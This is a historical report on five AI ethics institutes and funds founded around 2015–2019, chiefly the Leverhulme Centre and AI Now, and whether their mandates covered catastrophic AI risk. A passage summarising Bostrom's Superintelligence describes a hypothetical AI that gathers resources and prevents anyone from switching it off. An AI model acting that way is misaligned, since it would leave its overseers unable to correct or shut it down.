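# AI ethics institutes and funds founded in 2016–2019, and whether their mandates covered long-term risk

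## The five bodies and how to tell what their mandates covered

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Between December 2015 and June 2019, universities and donors in Britain and the United States announced five large bodies to work on it. All five promised to help AI turn out well, but some founders worried about a future machine more capable than any human, and others about software that courts and insurers were already using.

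A body's mandate is what it exists to study or fund. The question for each of the five bodies is whether its mandate covered the risk that AI could wreck a whole society or end humanity and, if not, who left that risk out and why.

The oldest is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (the Leverhulme Centre), led from Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then running the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), announced it in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015). The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the Fund) had two academic anchor institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Omidyar Network (2017), one of the donors, published the launch statement. The AI Now Institute opened at New York University later in 2017 (NYU Tandon, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute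 Launches*). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher, set out their plan for the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (Stanford HAI, 2018). The youngest, the Institute for Ethics in AI (the Oxford Institute), belongs to Oxford's Philosophy Faculty and held its launch event in February 2021 (University of Oxford, *Institute for Ethics in AI*).

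| Body | Announced | Opened | Host | Founders | First donors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | December 2015 | October 2016 | Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Huw Price, Zoubin Ghahramani, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million over ten years |
| AI Now | 2017 | November 2017 | New York University | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Ford Foundation and the Fund, among others | Early grants of $250,000 (Ford) and $662,000 (the Fund) |
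| The Fund | January 2017 | 2017 | The Miami Foundation | Its main donors, with the two anchors | Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman, Knight Foundation, Hewlett Foundation, Jim Pallotta | $27 million |
| HAI | October 2018 | March 2019 | Stanford | Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy | Unnamed at the launch | Target of more than $1 billion |
| Oxford Institute | June 2019 | February 2021 | Oxford's Philosophy Faculty | The university; director John Tasioulas | Stephen A. Schwarzman | A share of £150 million |

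The sums cover different things, and Oxford's is the most misleading because Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, gave his £150 million for an entire humanities centre. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* describes plans for the centre to house seven subject areas, a library, a 500-seat concert hall and the Oxford Institute, among others. The university gave no separate figure for the Institute. Schwarzman's total had reached £185 million when the building opened in autumn 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025).

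The $1 billion reported for Stanford HAI was a hoped-for sum, which Higher Ed Dive took from the Washington Post. The accounts in the *HAI 2020 annual report* (2021) show income of $17.8 million and spending of $9.8 million. Even the spending was more than six times the Leverhulme Centre's average annual funding, at the 2015 exchange rate. The total reported for the Fund is nearly right. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) puts the money raised at $26 million and lists every launch donor except Pallotta, whose $1 million pledge would account for the difference.

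The five bodies also overlapped in people and funding. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million to the Fund and then chaired HAI's first advisory council, on which Schwarzman had a seat by 2020. The Fund paid for work at both AI Now and the Leverhulme Centre. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, led the Leverhulme Centre's Californian branch and became a distinguished fellow of HAI. Crawford spoke at HAI's opening (Adams, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). Separate social circles therefore cannot fully explain any differences between the mandates.

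### The terms

Six terms need fixing, because the founders and their critics used them loosely.

- *Present harms* are damage from AI systems already in use. Crawford's examples at AI Now's launch were decisions about who gets insurance and who gets out of jail.
- *Long-term risk* is harm that people expect mainly from systems much more capable than those in use when a body was founded. Stephen Hawking gave an example at the Leverhulme Centre's opening, in a speech that appears in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*: a future AI might develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours.
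- *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, including human extinction. An AI system that let a small group take permanent control of a country would be a catastrophe in this sense even if nobody died.
- *Superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays; a system that beat the best scientists, generals and lawyers at their own work would.
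- *Value alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want or what is right. One approach is to have the system watch how people behave and infer their preferences.
- *Machine morality* is the question whether and how a machine can or should make moral judgements, which academics study under the name machine ethics. Whether a driverless car should choose whom to endanger in an unavoidable crash, the subject of MIT's Moral Machine experiment, is a case of it.

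Most of the difficulty comes from the term "long-term", which people use to mean both when a harm will come and how large it will be. The two don't always go together. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted lethal autonomous weapons among the near-term challenges in 2015, yet a war between armies of them could kill an enormous number of people. And a machine much more capable than anything in use in 2016 might cause no harm worse than some lawyers losing their jobs.

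People also disagreed about how far off the long term was. Most of the AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. The American public expected something like it far sooner. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* describes a June 2018 survey of 2,000 adults in which the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028, ten years later, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

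The scale of the harm is a more reliable test than its timing. We can tell from a body's papers whether it took up harm to a whole society, whatever its founders believed about dates. This test also doesn't require belief in superintelligence. Hawking's list of dangers included "new ways for the few to oppress the many", which could be catastrophic even without a machine that has a will of its own.

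### What the founders had in front of them, 2014–2016

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to bring the extreme case to a general audience. He argued, roughly, that once machines can do AI research as well as people, they may improve themselves quickly and far surpass human ability. In his view, high intelligence does not guarantee good values, so such a machine could have goals unrelated to anything people value. Almost any goal would also give it reasons to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. If its makers had got the goal wrong, they might be unable to correct it.

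The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group formed in 2014, brought Bostrom together with leading AI researchers in San Juan in January 2015. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) had four themes. Bostrom and Elon Musk both spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and another session asked how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The other two themes would have suited any of the five bodies: jobs, and law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone.

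The guest list was narrower. The caption to the group photograph lists six people who soon had a part in the Leverhulme Centre (Bostrom, Russell, Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Murray Shanahan and Margaret Boden), but none of the founders of AI Now or HAI. A photograph is weak evidence of who was invited, but the centre clearly grew out of the meeting, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda".

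Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute within days of the meeting. Most of it was for technical research on AI, and the rest was for related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). The first round drew nearly 300 applications and funded 37 projects, with $6 million from Musk's gift and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treated AI as a possible source of global catastrophe. One project aimed to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, while others aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions or studied how to keep weapons under human control. A £1 million grant went to Bostrom's institute at Oxford and to CSER at Cambridge for work on smarter-than-human machines, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

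A second set of worries came from news about existing technology. Looking back at the year donors conceived the Fund, Etulain and colleagues highlighted the first death in a car driving on autopilot, misinformation on social media around the Brexit vote and the American presidential election, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found racial bias in software used by law enforcement.

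Press coverage is a poor guide to what a body was for, because outsiders often confused the two sets. The Christian Science Monitor reported Musk's gift under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. When the Fund launched in January 2017, *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* grouped it with efforts to keep AI from becoming an existential threat and called it "another such program", but the Fund's own launch statement contains nothing about existential threats.

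### Four kinds of evidence

Donors' terms are the earliest source, and some are very precise. The Ford Foundation gave AI Now $250,000 in October 2017 for one post, to guide research on AI and civil rights. Other terms are very broad. The Leverhulme Trust asked applicants for "bold, disruptive thinking", which could fit a proposal in any field, so the applicants chose the subject.

Founders' statements are usually the fullest account of what a body meant to do. But they are also publicity, written to please a university, a donor and the newspapers, and they tend to use phrases broad enough to exclude nobody. The Fund's founders asked what controls would minimise AI's "potential harm to society", which could mean extinction, unfair loan decisions or both. The speaker's role also matters. Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre as a guest, so his speech shows what the hosts were happy for people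 to hear, but it isn't a research plan.

Projects and staff show what people did after the launch, though names can be misleading. HAI's first distinguished fellows included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who all now warn that AI could destroy humanity. But Bengio and Hinton became prominent for those warnings only in 2023, so their presence on a 2019 list is weak evidence of what Stanford intended at the time.

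Spending is the hardest evidence to misrepresent, provided that the accounts sort it by subject. HAI's accounts do not, and its 2020 report lists $2.4 million under "research programs" without separating safety research from medical imaging. The Fund's evaluators examined each grant, which is far more useful, but even then the recipient's name can be misleading. Long-term AI was central to the Leverhulme Centre, but the $252,291 it received from the Fund went to research on machine-learning systems that people can interpret, partly with European data protection law in mind.

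These kinds of evidence can conflict because different people produce them at different times. The Fund is the clearest case. Its donors and anchors wrote the launch statement. Later, to move quickly, its director and the two anchors found candidates for 29 of its grants through their own networks. A $250,000 grant went to the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named the Fund as one of two funders of the 2018 survey, in which 12% of respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", possibly to the point of human extinction. Someone who read only the launch statement would miss that grant, but the survey alone would give a very misleading picture of the Fund, since the grant was about 1% of the $23.3 million it gave away.

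### Four ratings

Each body gets one of four ratings, for catastrophic risk alone.

- *In the founding mandate*: the donors' terms, or the founders' statements at the time, named harm on that scale as something the body would study or fund.
- *Admitted in practice*: the founding papers were silent or vague, but the body later hired people, ran projects or paid for work on the subject.
- *Absent*: none of the four kinds of evidence shows any such work or any intention to do it.
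- *Rejected in so many words*: someone with authority over the body stated that it would not work on catastrophic risk, or that such work was a mistake.

The distinction between the last two categories matters most. A founder who lists bias, privacy and jobs may never have considered extinction, rather than refused to think about it. Critics on both sides of the later quarrel have been quick to interpret silence as contempt. A single grant is enough to qualify as "admitted in practice", so that label needs to be reported with the share of money or staff involved.

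Each rating also needs a date, because the bodies have changed. The Fund closed in 2022. The AI Now Institute says it has operated as an independent organisation since mid-2022 and takes no corporate money. In May 2026 Stanford University (2026) announced that it was merging HAI with its data science initiative, under HAI's name. The bodies' current work is weak evidence of what their founders intended, so the ratings describe the founding years unless a later date is given.

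## The Leverhulme Centre: present and long-term questions in one institute

The founders of the Leverhulme Centre wanted one institute to study both the AI of their day and future machines that might be far more intelligent than people. Three men made most of the public case for combining the two. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, directed the centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the bid that won its funding. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, became its executive director in 2016.

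### The case for combining them

Price thought that intelligent machines were probably coming, but that nobody could say when. In Aeon's *Now it’s time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016), he wrote that most AI specialists considered them more likely than not within the century. "Machinocene" is his name for an age of intelligent machines. In the version of the essay in The Fountain, the magazine of Trinity College, Cambridge, he added that preparing was too large a task for any one institution, company or country.

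Price wanted to start by building a community of researchers. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, he called the centre's projects the "root structure" of that community. Each project had its own subject, such as fairness in machine learning, but was also a way to bring good people from other fields into work on the larger problem. A computer scientist who came to study how to explain loan software's decisions might stay to work on much more powerful systems.

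Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the best people in the field to be able to expect lasting careers, and ten years of funding, with about ten new postdoctoral posts, was a large step towards that. He also wanted to put CSER's concerns about the risks of advanced AI "in a broader context", alongside subjects such as different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology.

Cave's argument is the strongest, because it works even for people who think superintelligence is a fantasy. He said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, from November 2023, that the last industrial revolution had fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion, and had produced the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere. None of those disasters required a machine with a will of its own. He warned in the BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology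 and Humanity* that technology can easily provoke the collapse of democracy and all-out war. If AI causes a catastrophe in that way, someone who studies its effect on elections today may already be studying the early stages.

According to Cave, people who work on present systems also need to think about the long term. Regulators should have some idea of how AI might work in five or ten years, or they will write rules for technology that is no longer in use.

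Cave gave these reasons a year after the release of ChatGPT, so they are evidence of how he defended the joint mandate, not of why anyone chose it in 2015. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued in a 2019 paper for linking the two sets of concerns. His later reasons support having both kinds of researcher at one institute, but a director with one post to fill still has to choose between an expert on biased hospital software and an expert on machines that resist correction.

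### A competition with no set subject

In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, announced a competition for new research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years. It let applicants choose the topic and did not ask for a centre on AI. In the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Trust asked for work of "the greatest originality" that might bring a new mix of disciplines to an emerging topic of importance to society. It also reminded applicants that it had a reputation for backing "somewhat higher risk" research, meaning research that might fail.

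Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015) has the best account of how universities handled the call, from a research officer at one of them. The officer found the guidelines scant and the demands nearly impossible, because a proposal had to be realistic yet so new that no equivalent centre existed anywhere. When the officer rang the Trust to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant, the staff seemed surprised by the question and said it was something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work.

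Each university could make only one bid. At the officer's university, ten groups competed to make it, and a panel from across the faculties chose one. Cambridge must also have made some choice of this kind, so the university helped decide, before the Trust saw any proposal, that the money would go to AI.

The novelty rule may have done the most to shape the mandate. Cambridge already had CSER, which studied threats to human survival. Oxford already had Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the largest in the world to work on smarter-than-human AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). A bid for a centre on human extinction through AI would have looked like a copy of one or the other, so joining the subject to philosophy, law and the study of existing systems would have set the bid apart. This is a guess, since none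 of the founders gave it as a reason, but the Trust clearly cared about novelty. Smith (2017), who interviewed its director, Gordon Marshall, about the second round of the competition, reported that new centres must not duplicate work already under way on a similar scale.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) developed the Cambridge bid with CRASSH, the university's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's executive director. Price was academic director of both CSER and the Leverhulme Centre in 2016, according to the author's note to The Long and Short's *We need the best of human intelligence*. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, joined the new centre's advisory board. Despite these ties, the bidders planned the Leverhulme Centre as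 an institution separate from CSER.

The Trust chose four winners. Besides the Cambridge centre, they were centres for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. Marshall wrote in the Leverhulme Trust's newsletter (2016) that the Cambridge centre would develop a new field of research "on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence", but did not mention short-term impacts.

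In Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, Marshall described all four awards as a vote of confidence in British researchers at a time when money for scholarship was tight. His stated reasons had little to do with AI, and he expressed no view on whether intelligent machines were dangerous.

### Two announcements on one day

Cambridge and Ó hÉigeartaigh both announced the grant on 3 December 2015 but described the centre differently. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the website of the Future of Life Institute, whose readers already worried about advanced AI. He described "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI" as core to the centre's work. He said its remit would include some near-term problems and be broader than that of CSER, whose AI work he said focused on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. He also told readers about AI safety jobs elsewhere, including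 at Bostrom's institute and at MIRI, a Californian group that studied how to control superintelligent machines.

In its press release for the public, the University of Cambridge (2015) said the centre would explore the opportunities and challenges of AI "both short and long term", without prioritising either. A reader who compared only this phrase with Ó hÉigeartaigh's might conclude that Cambridge had toned down the plan for the public, or that he had exaggerated it for his friends.

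The rest of the release makes both readings unlikely. It opens with the prospect of human-level intelligence in computers and goes on to machines "much more intelligent than humans". In it, Russell calls their arrival the biggest event in human history, and Hawking calls it the best or worst. This is the "development" that the centre was to study in the short and long term. The release does not mention bias, privacy or unemployment, and the closest it comes to a present harm is a mention of autonomous weapons and drones. Ó hÉigeartaigh also posted the whole release below his own note, so he evidently saw no conflict between them.

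The difference depended mostly on the audience. Other people involved emphasised the long term when they described the centre briefly. Marshall did so for the Trust and Trinity College for Price, as did Ian Goldin, director of the Oxford Martin School, the parent body of Bostrom's institute. Bostrom was pleased that the money would let his institute expand its research on superintelligence. He led the centre's Oxford branch, or "spoke", while Murray Shanahan led the one at Imperial College London and Russell the one at Berkeley.

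Still, because the university's version included the words "short term", the centre could take on a project on, say, racial bias in healthcare without justifying it as a contribution to long-term safety. It would have needed that justification if Ó hÉigeartaigh's sentence had been its only charter.

### From ten projects to five programmes

The centre opened in October 2016 with plans for seven projects over three years. The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) names four of them, which cover the values behind the science of intelligence, policy and responsible innovation, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. The speeches at the opening covered a wider range of fears. Hawking feared an AI with a will of its own, while Margaret Boden, a pioneer in the philosophy of AI and a member of the advisory board, was more worried about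 AI's limitations, which she said posed grave dangers if people used it uncritically.

*Completed Projects*, an archive of ten finished projects, is the fullest list of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's early work. One project, on value alignment, looked for ways to stop AI systems from accidentally working against human values. This was the central problem of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, although the project's summary does not mention extinction. Another project tried to map possible breakthroughs in AI and their consequences for society, so that people could anticipate them.

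Several of the other projects started from a present problem and connected it to the long term. The autonomous weapons project is the clearest example. Its leaders began from the point that military demand was a strong incentive to develop high-level AI, rather than from the laws of war. If that is right, a treaty on weapons might also slow or redirect the technology that worried Bostrom. The policy project cited the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference as a sign that the AI industry might develop a culture of safety. The democracy project concerned what kind of politics could control AI.

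A few projects had little to do with risk. Two were about augmentation, the use of technology to extend human abilities, and one started with Socrates' fear that new tools would weaken our minds. Two more examined the values hidden in scientific ideas of intelligence. Their descriptions were nearly identical, so one probably continued the other.

Price later counted ten projects under way. He listed the alignment of AI with human values first, then fair and interpretable machine learning (the Fund gave the centre a grant for work on interpretability), then democracy and the stories people tell about AI. Most projects employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and most involved more than one institution. The mixture fits the 2015 plan fairly well, with long-term safety prominent but only one subject among several.

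Three of the first project leaders at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence finished in March 2020. The centre came to organise its work in five programmes, which it describes as follows.

| Programme | Aim |
|---|---|
| Kinds of intelligence | To compare the intelligence of machines, humans and other animals |
| AI: Futures and responsibility | To understand how the long-term development of AI can be safe and beneficial |
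| AI: Narratives and justice | To understand how culture shapes AI, and the effects on diversity and justice |
| AI: Trust and society | To examine the impact of AI on society today, including on fairness and democracy |
| AI: Innovation and praxis | To develop practical tools and methods for beneficial AI |

Only one of the centre's five programmes, AI: Futures and Responsibility, has long-term safety as its stated aim. The centre runs it jointly with CSER, and its researchers ask how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society". None of the programmes explicitly names catastrophe, though this phrase comes closest.

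Counting programmes is a rough measure, since one may be several times as large as another. The first programme in the table is also hard to classify as present or long-term, because a good test of how a machine's abilities compare with those of a crow or a child is useful both to someone worried about superintelligence and to someone deciding whether to trust a driverless car.

### Whether the weight moved

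Stephen Cave's books and a project he led fit the same pattern as the programmes. He edited or co-edited *AI Narratives* (2020), *Feminist AI* (2023) and *Imagining AI* (2023), according to Bokförlaget Stolpe's *Stephen Cave*. The books are about how culture and power shape AI, and none is about long-term safety. The project, run with the University of Bonn and funded by the German Mercator Foundation, was on "just and sustainable" AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence introduced it with the examples of racial bias in healthcare and misinformation that erodes faith in democracies.

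The University of Cambridge mostly used examples from present-day policy to demonstrate the centre's influence. In *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, it credited the centre with helping to put AI governance into the remit of a new British government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and with leading a track on trust at a United Nations summit. The dangers of AI it listed ranged from opaque algorithms to damage to democracy. However, a list of achievements is bound to favour present questions, because nobody can yet show that the centre has prevented a catastrophe.

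The centre's description of itself also changed. In 2015 its founders had talked about machines more intelligent than people. The centre's later summary, *About the project*, describes it as exploring the "nature, ethics and impact" of AI and lists about a dozen topics, including automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI, injustice and the natural environment, but not superintelligence or value alignment. Hawking's line about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity is still there, but only as a rhetorical opening.

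The Leverhulme Centre's focus probably did shift towards present questions, but less than the change in its publicity suggests. Its projects covered both present and long-term questions from the start, and its long-term programme survived. A wish to avoid duplication could also explain part of the shift. CSER, a short walk away, already studied extinction, so researchers the centre hired for that purpose risked repeating CSER's work. The more closely the two cooperated, the less the Leverhulme Centre needed to study extinction itself.

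### One roof with CSER

In November 2023 Cambridge put the two centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as its director. A third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, develops AI systems as well as studying them. The university wrote at the launch that the worst failures of new technology "could be existential", but it gave the institute a broad programme that included the misuse of generative AI, lessons from Covid-19 and machines that respond to emotion.

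The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that its three centres would continue to work in their own areas after the merger. On its home page in 2026, the institute described CSER as studying risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and the Leverhulme Centre as studying the nature, ethics and impact of AI. In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh had described a less clear division, in which the new centre's remit would be broader than CSER's work on AI but not separate from it.

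Staff appointments are less clear-cut. Of the 27 people in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* list for 2026, 20 belong to the Leverhulme Centre. The list includes Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who still directs a programme, but not Price. It is hard to tell from most of the job titles who works on what, but the fields named in the others include ethical design and the law of AI.

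Rachel Adams has become executive director, while Cave remains academic director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Adams wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about global inequality, and helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy. Her research is on AI policy, decolonisation, gender and human rights, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. Her appointment is the most significant one at the centre. It probably won't move the centre back towards superintelligence, although an executive director doesn't choose every project.

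In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced new lecturers, including Lucius Caviola, who joined the Leverhulme Centre to study AI's effects on society and the psychology of moral decisions, and Dorian Peters, who joined it to work on design for health and wellbeing. CSER's new AI specialist, Alexandru Marcoci, studies AI's impact on social and democratic institutions, work that would have fitted at least as well in the Leverhulme Centre. Cave's argument would lead one to expect this, since he counts the failure of democratic institutions among the ways technology ends in disaster.

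### After the ten-year grant

The centre will have been open for ten years in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh promised in 2015 to build longer-lasting funding on top of the Leverhulme money, but no single gift as large as Leverhulme's seems to have followed. In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge appeals for partnerships with philanthropists and companies and takes donations by card. The text is almost the same as the centre's earlier summary, but without the words "Funded by the Leverhulme Trust".

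The centre appears to have a mixture of university posts, teaching and project grants instead of one large grant. Teaching has grown quickly. By late 2023 a part-time master's course in AI ethics was in its fourth year, with students from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service, and the centre had just started a second master's course, the MPhil. The centre also wanted a doctoral programme.

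This change in funding matters for the mandate. The Leverhulme Trust had paid for ten years of research that might come to nothing, on a subject that the applicants chose. Students from a hospital or a council have systems to buy and rules to follow now, and a foundation that funds one project usually wants results within a few years. A centre that depends on such income can still study catastrophe, but it has less freedom to do so without seeking approval. A corporate donor might also prefer some questions to others, although there is no evidence that this has happened at Cambridge.

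The Oxford partnership seems to have lapsed. A job advertisement by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from soon after the MPhil began, still lists Oxford as a partner alongside Imperial and Berkeley, but the centre's summary and the university's appeal list only the other two. Oxford was already missing from the summary while the Trust was still funding the centre, so the end of the grant cannot be the whole explanation. The closure of Bostrom's institute in 2024 is a more likely cause. Individual researchers at the two universities may well still work together, but the centre has lost the branch most firmly committed to studying superintelligence.

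### The rating

The Leverhulme Centre belongs under *in the founding mandate* for catastrophic risk, though the founders' statements only narrowly justify this. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI, and he called its remit broader than catastrophic risk and superintelligence, which implies that it included them. The donor's terms would not be enough on their own, since "long-term impacts" could mean anything from unemployment to extinction.

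The founders put Bostrom in charge of one of the centre's four sites and made value alignment one of its projects. They would hardly have done either if they had meant to leave the study of human extinction to CSER. A strict reader could object that "broader" sometimes means "different", and that none of the founders explicitly wrote that the centre would study extinction. The rating holds for 2015 and 2016. By 2026 the centre's most explicit commitment to studying extreme harm was the programme it shared with CSER.

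## AI Now: the harms of systems already in use

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, founded AI Now. They began by studying software that judges, hospitals and employers had already bought. They thought that AI was already harming people, that hardly anyone was studying how, and that talk of superintelligence was drawing attention away from these harms.

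### The case for starting with the present

In a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom about machines smarter than humans had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" and a "distraction" from the real problems of sexism and racism in software that sorts and judges people.

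In the essay's closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that the biggest threat to them was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She wrote that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

Crawford's argument is partly about who notices which risks. Courts and landlords are unlikely to misjudge a rich man, so he has little to fear from AI until it can threaten everyone, and he sees the danger as lying in the future. That could explain why donors funded the work they did. The argument doesn't show that superintelligence is harmless, and Crawford didn't claim that it does.

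She made the case more carefully that October in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, written with Ryan Calo, a law professor (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They pointed out that hospitals and courts were using autonomous systems although there was no agreed way to measure the lasting effects on people. The court software that ProPublica had investigated, which predicts reoffending, wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Police in Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. It made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime.

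Their best example, which doesn't involve prejudice, is a machine-learning system that was good at predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications but recommended sending patients with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the hospital sent every asthmatic patient straight to intensive care, so those patients rarely appeared in the records as needing further care, and the system learned to classify them as low-risk. This error could have arisen without any mistake by the programmers, and understanding it required knowing how the hospital worked.

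Crawford and Calo described three common responses to such problems. Companies fixed faults after a public outcry, designers asked likely users about their values, and commentators ran thought experiments about machines that destroy us or driverless cars that choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo thought all three were valuable but insufficient, even together. A puzzle about whom a car should hit, for instance, doesn't help a city decide whether to spend money on driverless cars or public transport.

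They proposed "social-systems analysis", in which researchers from law, sociology, anthropology and other fields study a system's effects on everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation. They also asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on this work.

The word "valuable" is a concession, because in June Crawford had treated superintelligence as a distraction. By October she and Calo were saying that it took up too much of the debate, although the line above their article still used the word "distracting". Researchers have since run experiments to test whether such talk draws attention away from present harms.

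The founders also believed that they were filling a gap. AI Now's early mission statement, which the database LittleSis preserves, claimed that the vast majority of AI systems were going into use with minimal oversight and little research into their broader effects. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called the institute the first university research centre to focus specifically on AI's social significance. The Leverhulme Centre had opened a year earlier, with fairness as only one of its subjects, so the claim would be doubtful without the word "specifically".

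### The White House workshops

AI Now's scope took shape in public workshops that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held in 2016. The Kurzweil Library's *White House to study benefits and risks of AI* (2016) lists the titles of the four workshops that officials announced in May. The official list, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes a fifth, in Palo Alto.

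| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject | Hosts alongside the OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Two computer science associations |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
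| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The New York workshop was the first AI Now symposium. It was announced in May as "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term", so its scope was already limited to the near term two months before the experts met. Crawford, Whittaker and four co-authors gave their report on it almost the same title.

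It is unclear who chose the phrase. Ed Felten, a White House official, announced the series, and Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) named Crawford and Whittaker only as scheduled speakers. But Crawford and Whittaker chaired the New York event, and Crawford and Calo wrote that they had helped to organise the workshops. The founders and the officials probably decided the scope together.

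According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare during the day and a public programme in the evening. Crawford's list of publications records that the 25-page report was submitted to the OSTP.

The White House workshop on safety and control had taken place in Pittsburgh nine days earlier. Most of it was also about present problems, although its title might suggest future ones. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) described a meeting of 17 technical experts and gave the example of a car that enters a construction zone on a rainy night and has to get a human driver's attention to hand over control. William Scherlis, the organiser, wanted engineers to make safety part of their ordinary practice without giving up too much performance.

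Some people who worried about much more powerful systems did attend. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers at a technical session the day before, along with Dario Amodei, then at Google and now head of the AI company Anthropic. But one attendee, who took notes on anything relevant to controlling superintelligence, warned in *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* that the subject came up less often than the notes suggested.

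The White House had therefore divided the subject by discipline more than by time horizon. Engineers at the safety workshop in Pittsburgh discussed how to make systems reliable, while experts in New York discussed how those systems affected people. Superintelligence was a minor subject even in Pittsburgh. MIRI, which wanted the subject studied, still called the government's final report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the report recommended some research on longer-term capabilities.

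AI Now kept this series' focus on the near term. The series had treated safety as a separate topic, but a year later AI Now's founders included it among their own.

### Four research areas

Crawford and Whittaker announced the institute at their second symposium, in the summer of 2017. In the opening talk (*AI Now 2017 Symposium*, 2017), they described AI as "no longer the dream of distant futures" but a "grab-bag of techniques" that companies and governments were building into "banal back-end systems".

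Defining AI as a grab-bag of separate products strongly influenced AI Now's scope. On that view, no single thing is on its way to becoming more intelligent than we are, and it makes sense to study each product where people use it. Price, at the Leverhulme Centre, instead wrote about intelligent machines as one great event to prepare for. The grab-bag definition was fair in 2017 but is now dated, because a single model can do work that once needed many separate systems.

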